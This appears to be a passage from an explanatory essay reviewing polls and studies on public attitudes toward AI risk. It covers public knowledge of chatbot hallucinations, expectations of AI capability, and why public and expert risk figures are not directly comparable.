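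The same experiment suggests why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI. Some participants first read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic one raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but none of the statements gave politicians an obvious way to mobilize supporters. The optimistic and balanced ones lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. People also responded more to the statement that opposed their existing view of AI. This brought the two sides closer together, which would make AI less useful to a party looking for a divisive issue.

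LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. However, people are poor judges of why their habits change, and the question gave them a respectable reason to choose. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half the country still used AI every week. Usage records from August and October would be better evidence than either poll of whether people cut back.

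### What people know about AI

Most Americans know that chatbots make mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. The survey included several statements about "hallucinations", the errors and inventions that AI systems present as fact.

| Statement | True or false | Right | Wrong | Neither |
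|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's definitive answer might still be wrong | True | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | True | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| An AI connected to the internet never makes things up | False | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth | False | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it | False | 49% | 15% | 36% |

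People did worst on the two statements about errors being the user's fault. They may also know a little less than the table suggests, because survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, which raises their scores on the true ones. Only 40% said they knew what it means to say that AI is hallucinating.

Fewer people know how the technology works. Battiston and colleagues asked people whether large language models work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or by a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. They paid for correct answers, yet only 24% of the control group chose prediction. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so many people must have held a wrong idea or not answered. Only about 12% came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high.

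For judging the warnings of September 2026, people's beliefs about AI progress matter more than knowing that a language model predicts text, which doesn't show how dangerous the model is. In its spring poll, YouGov asked Americans how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years.

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
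| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |

Americans expected surprisingly little of AI after ten more years of development, especially in software and science, the fields most relevant to fears that AI will improve itself. But in the same poll, 54% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Perhaps people think of films when they read "more intelligent" and of the programs on their phones when they read "creating software". Either way, many people who say they fear extinction don't seem to share the premise of Coxon's warning, that AI will soon be far more capable than it is today.

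Anthis and colleagues help explain how people can hold such a mixture of beliefs. They describe AI professionals using ready-made frames to cope with four difficulties: keeping up with the news, talking to people from other groups, deciding who is responsible for AI's effects, and trading one goal against another. Their work does not test public knowledge. One of the main disputes is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a mind. They warn that a nuanced position is hard to promote once people have settled into a familiar frame.

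That dispute may be behind a result in the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which more people feared humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than feared AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%). CBS found the same order. Either fear is reasonable, since both dangers are real and nobody knows which is larger. But someone who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally worry about who uses it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems can do only what humans tell them to do, and 33% disagreed. The attack on Hugging Face makes that belief look risky, although someone could reply that people had set the agents their task.

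### Comparing the public with experts

The 63% in Politico's poll is a share of people, while the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 is a probability, so the gap between them doesn't show that the public is more alarmed. If every American put the chance of extinction at 10% and called that a moderate risk, Politico would have reported 100%, even though the average American's estimate would have been below the researchers' mean of 16.2%. A fair comparison would require both groups to give a number in answer to the same question, over the same period.

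In an early 2026 YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some kind of technology would end the human race, as were 43% of people who had ever worked in technology. The question didn't mention AI, though, and many people who have worked in technology have never trained an AI model.

Familiarity with AI also has no simple relation to fear of it. In the 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reports, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in summer 2026 that only 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. Regular users may see both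 more promise and more danger in AI. Opinions may also have changed since 2023, when most users were early adopters. And people who say they know a great deal about AI may not know as much as they think.

None of these studies links extreme coverage with better or worse knowledge of AI's risks. Eom and colleagues found that people who paid more attention to the media, especially to stories about the politics and ethics of new technologies, were more supportive of AI research and its funding. This correlation concerns support rather than knowledge, and attention to the news doesn't measure how extreme the news was. Battiston and colleagues assigned people to optimistic and pessimistic statements, but they asked their knowledge questions beforehand, so they can't tell whether people learned anything from the statements.

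A useful study would give some people a week of alarming articles and others a week of promising or restrained ones, then question everyone again a month later. The questions would cover whether the warnings concern today's chatbots or later systems, how a system might come to act against its makers' wishes, and roughly what odds researchers give. A participant could become both much more frightened and much better informed, but existing polls would measure only the increase in fear.
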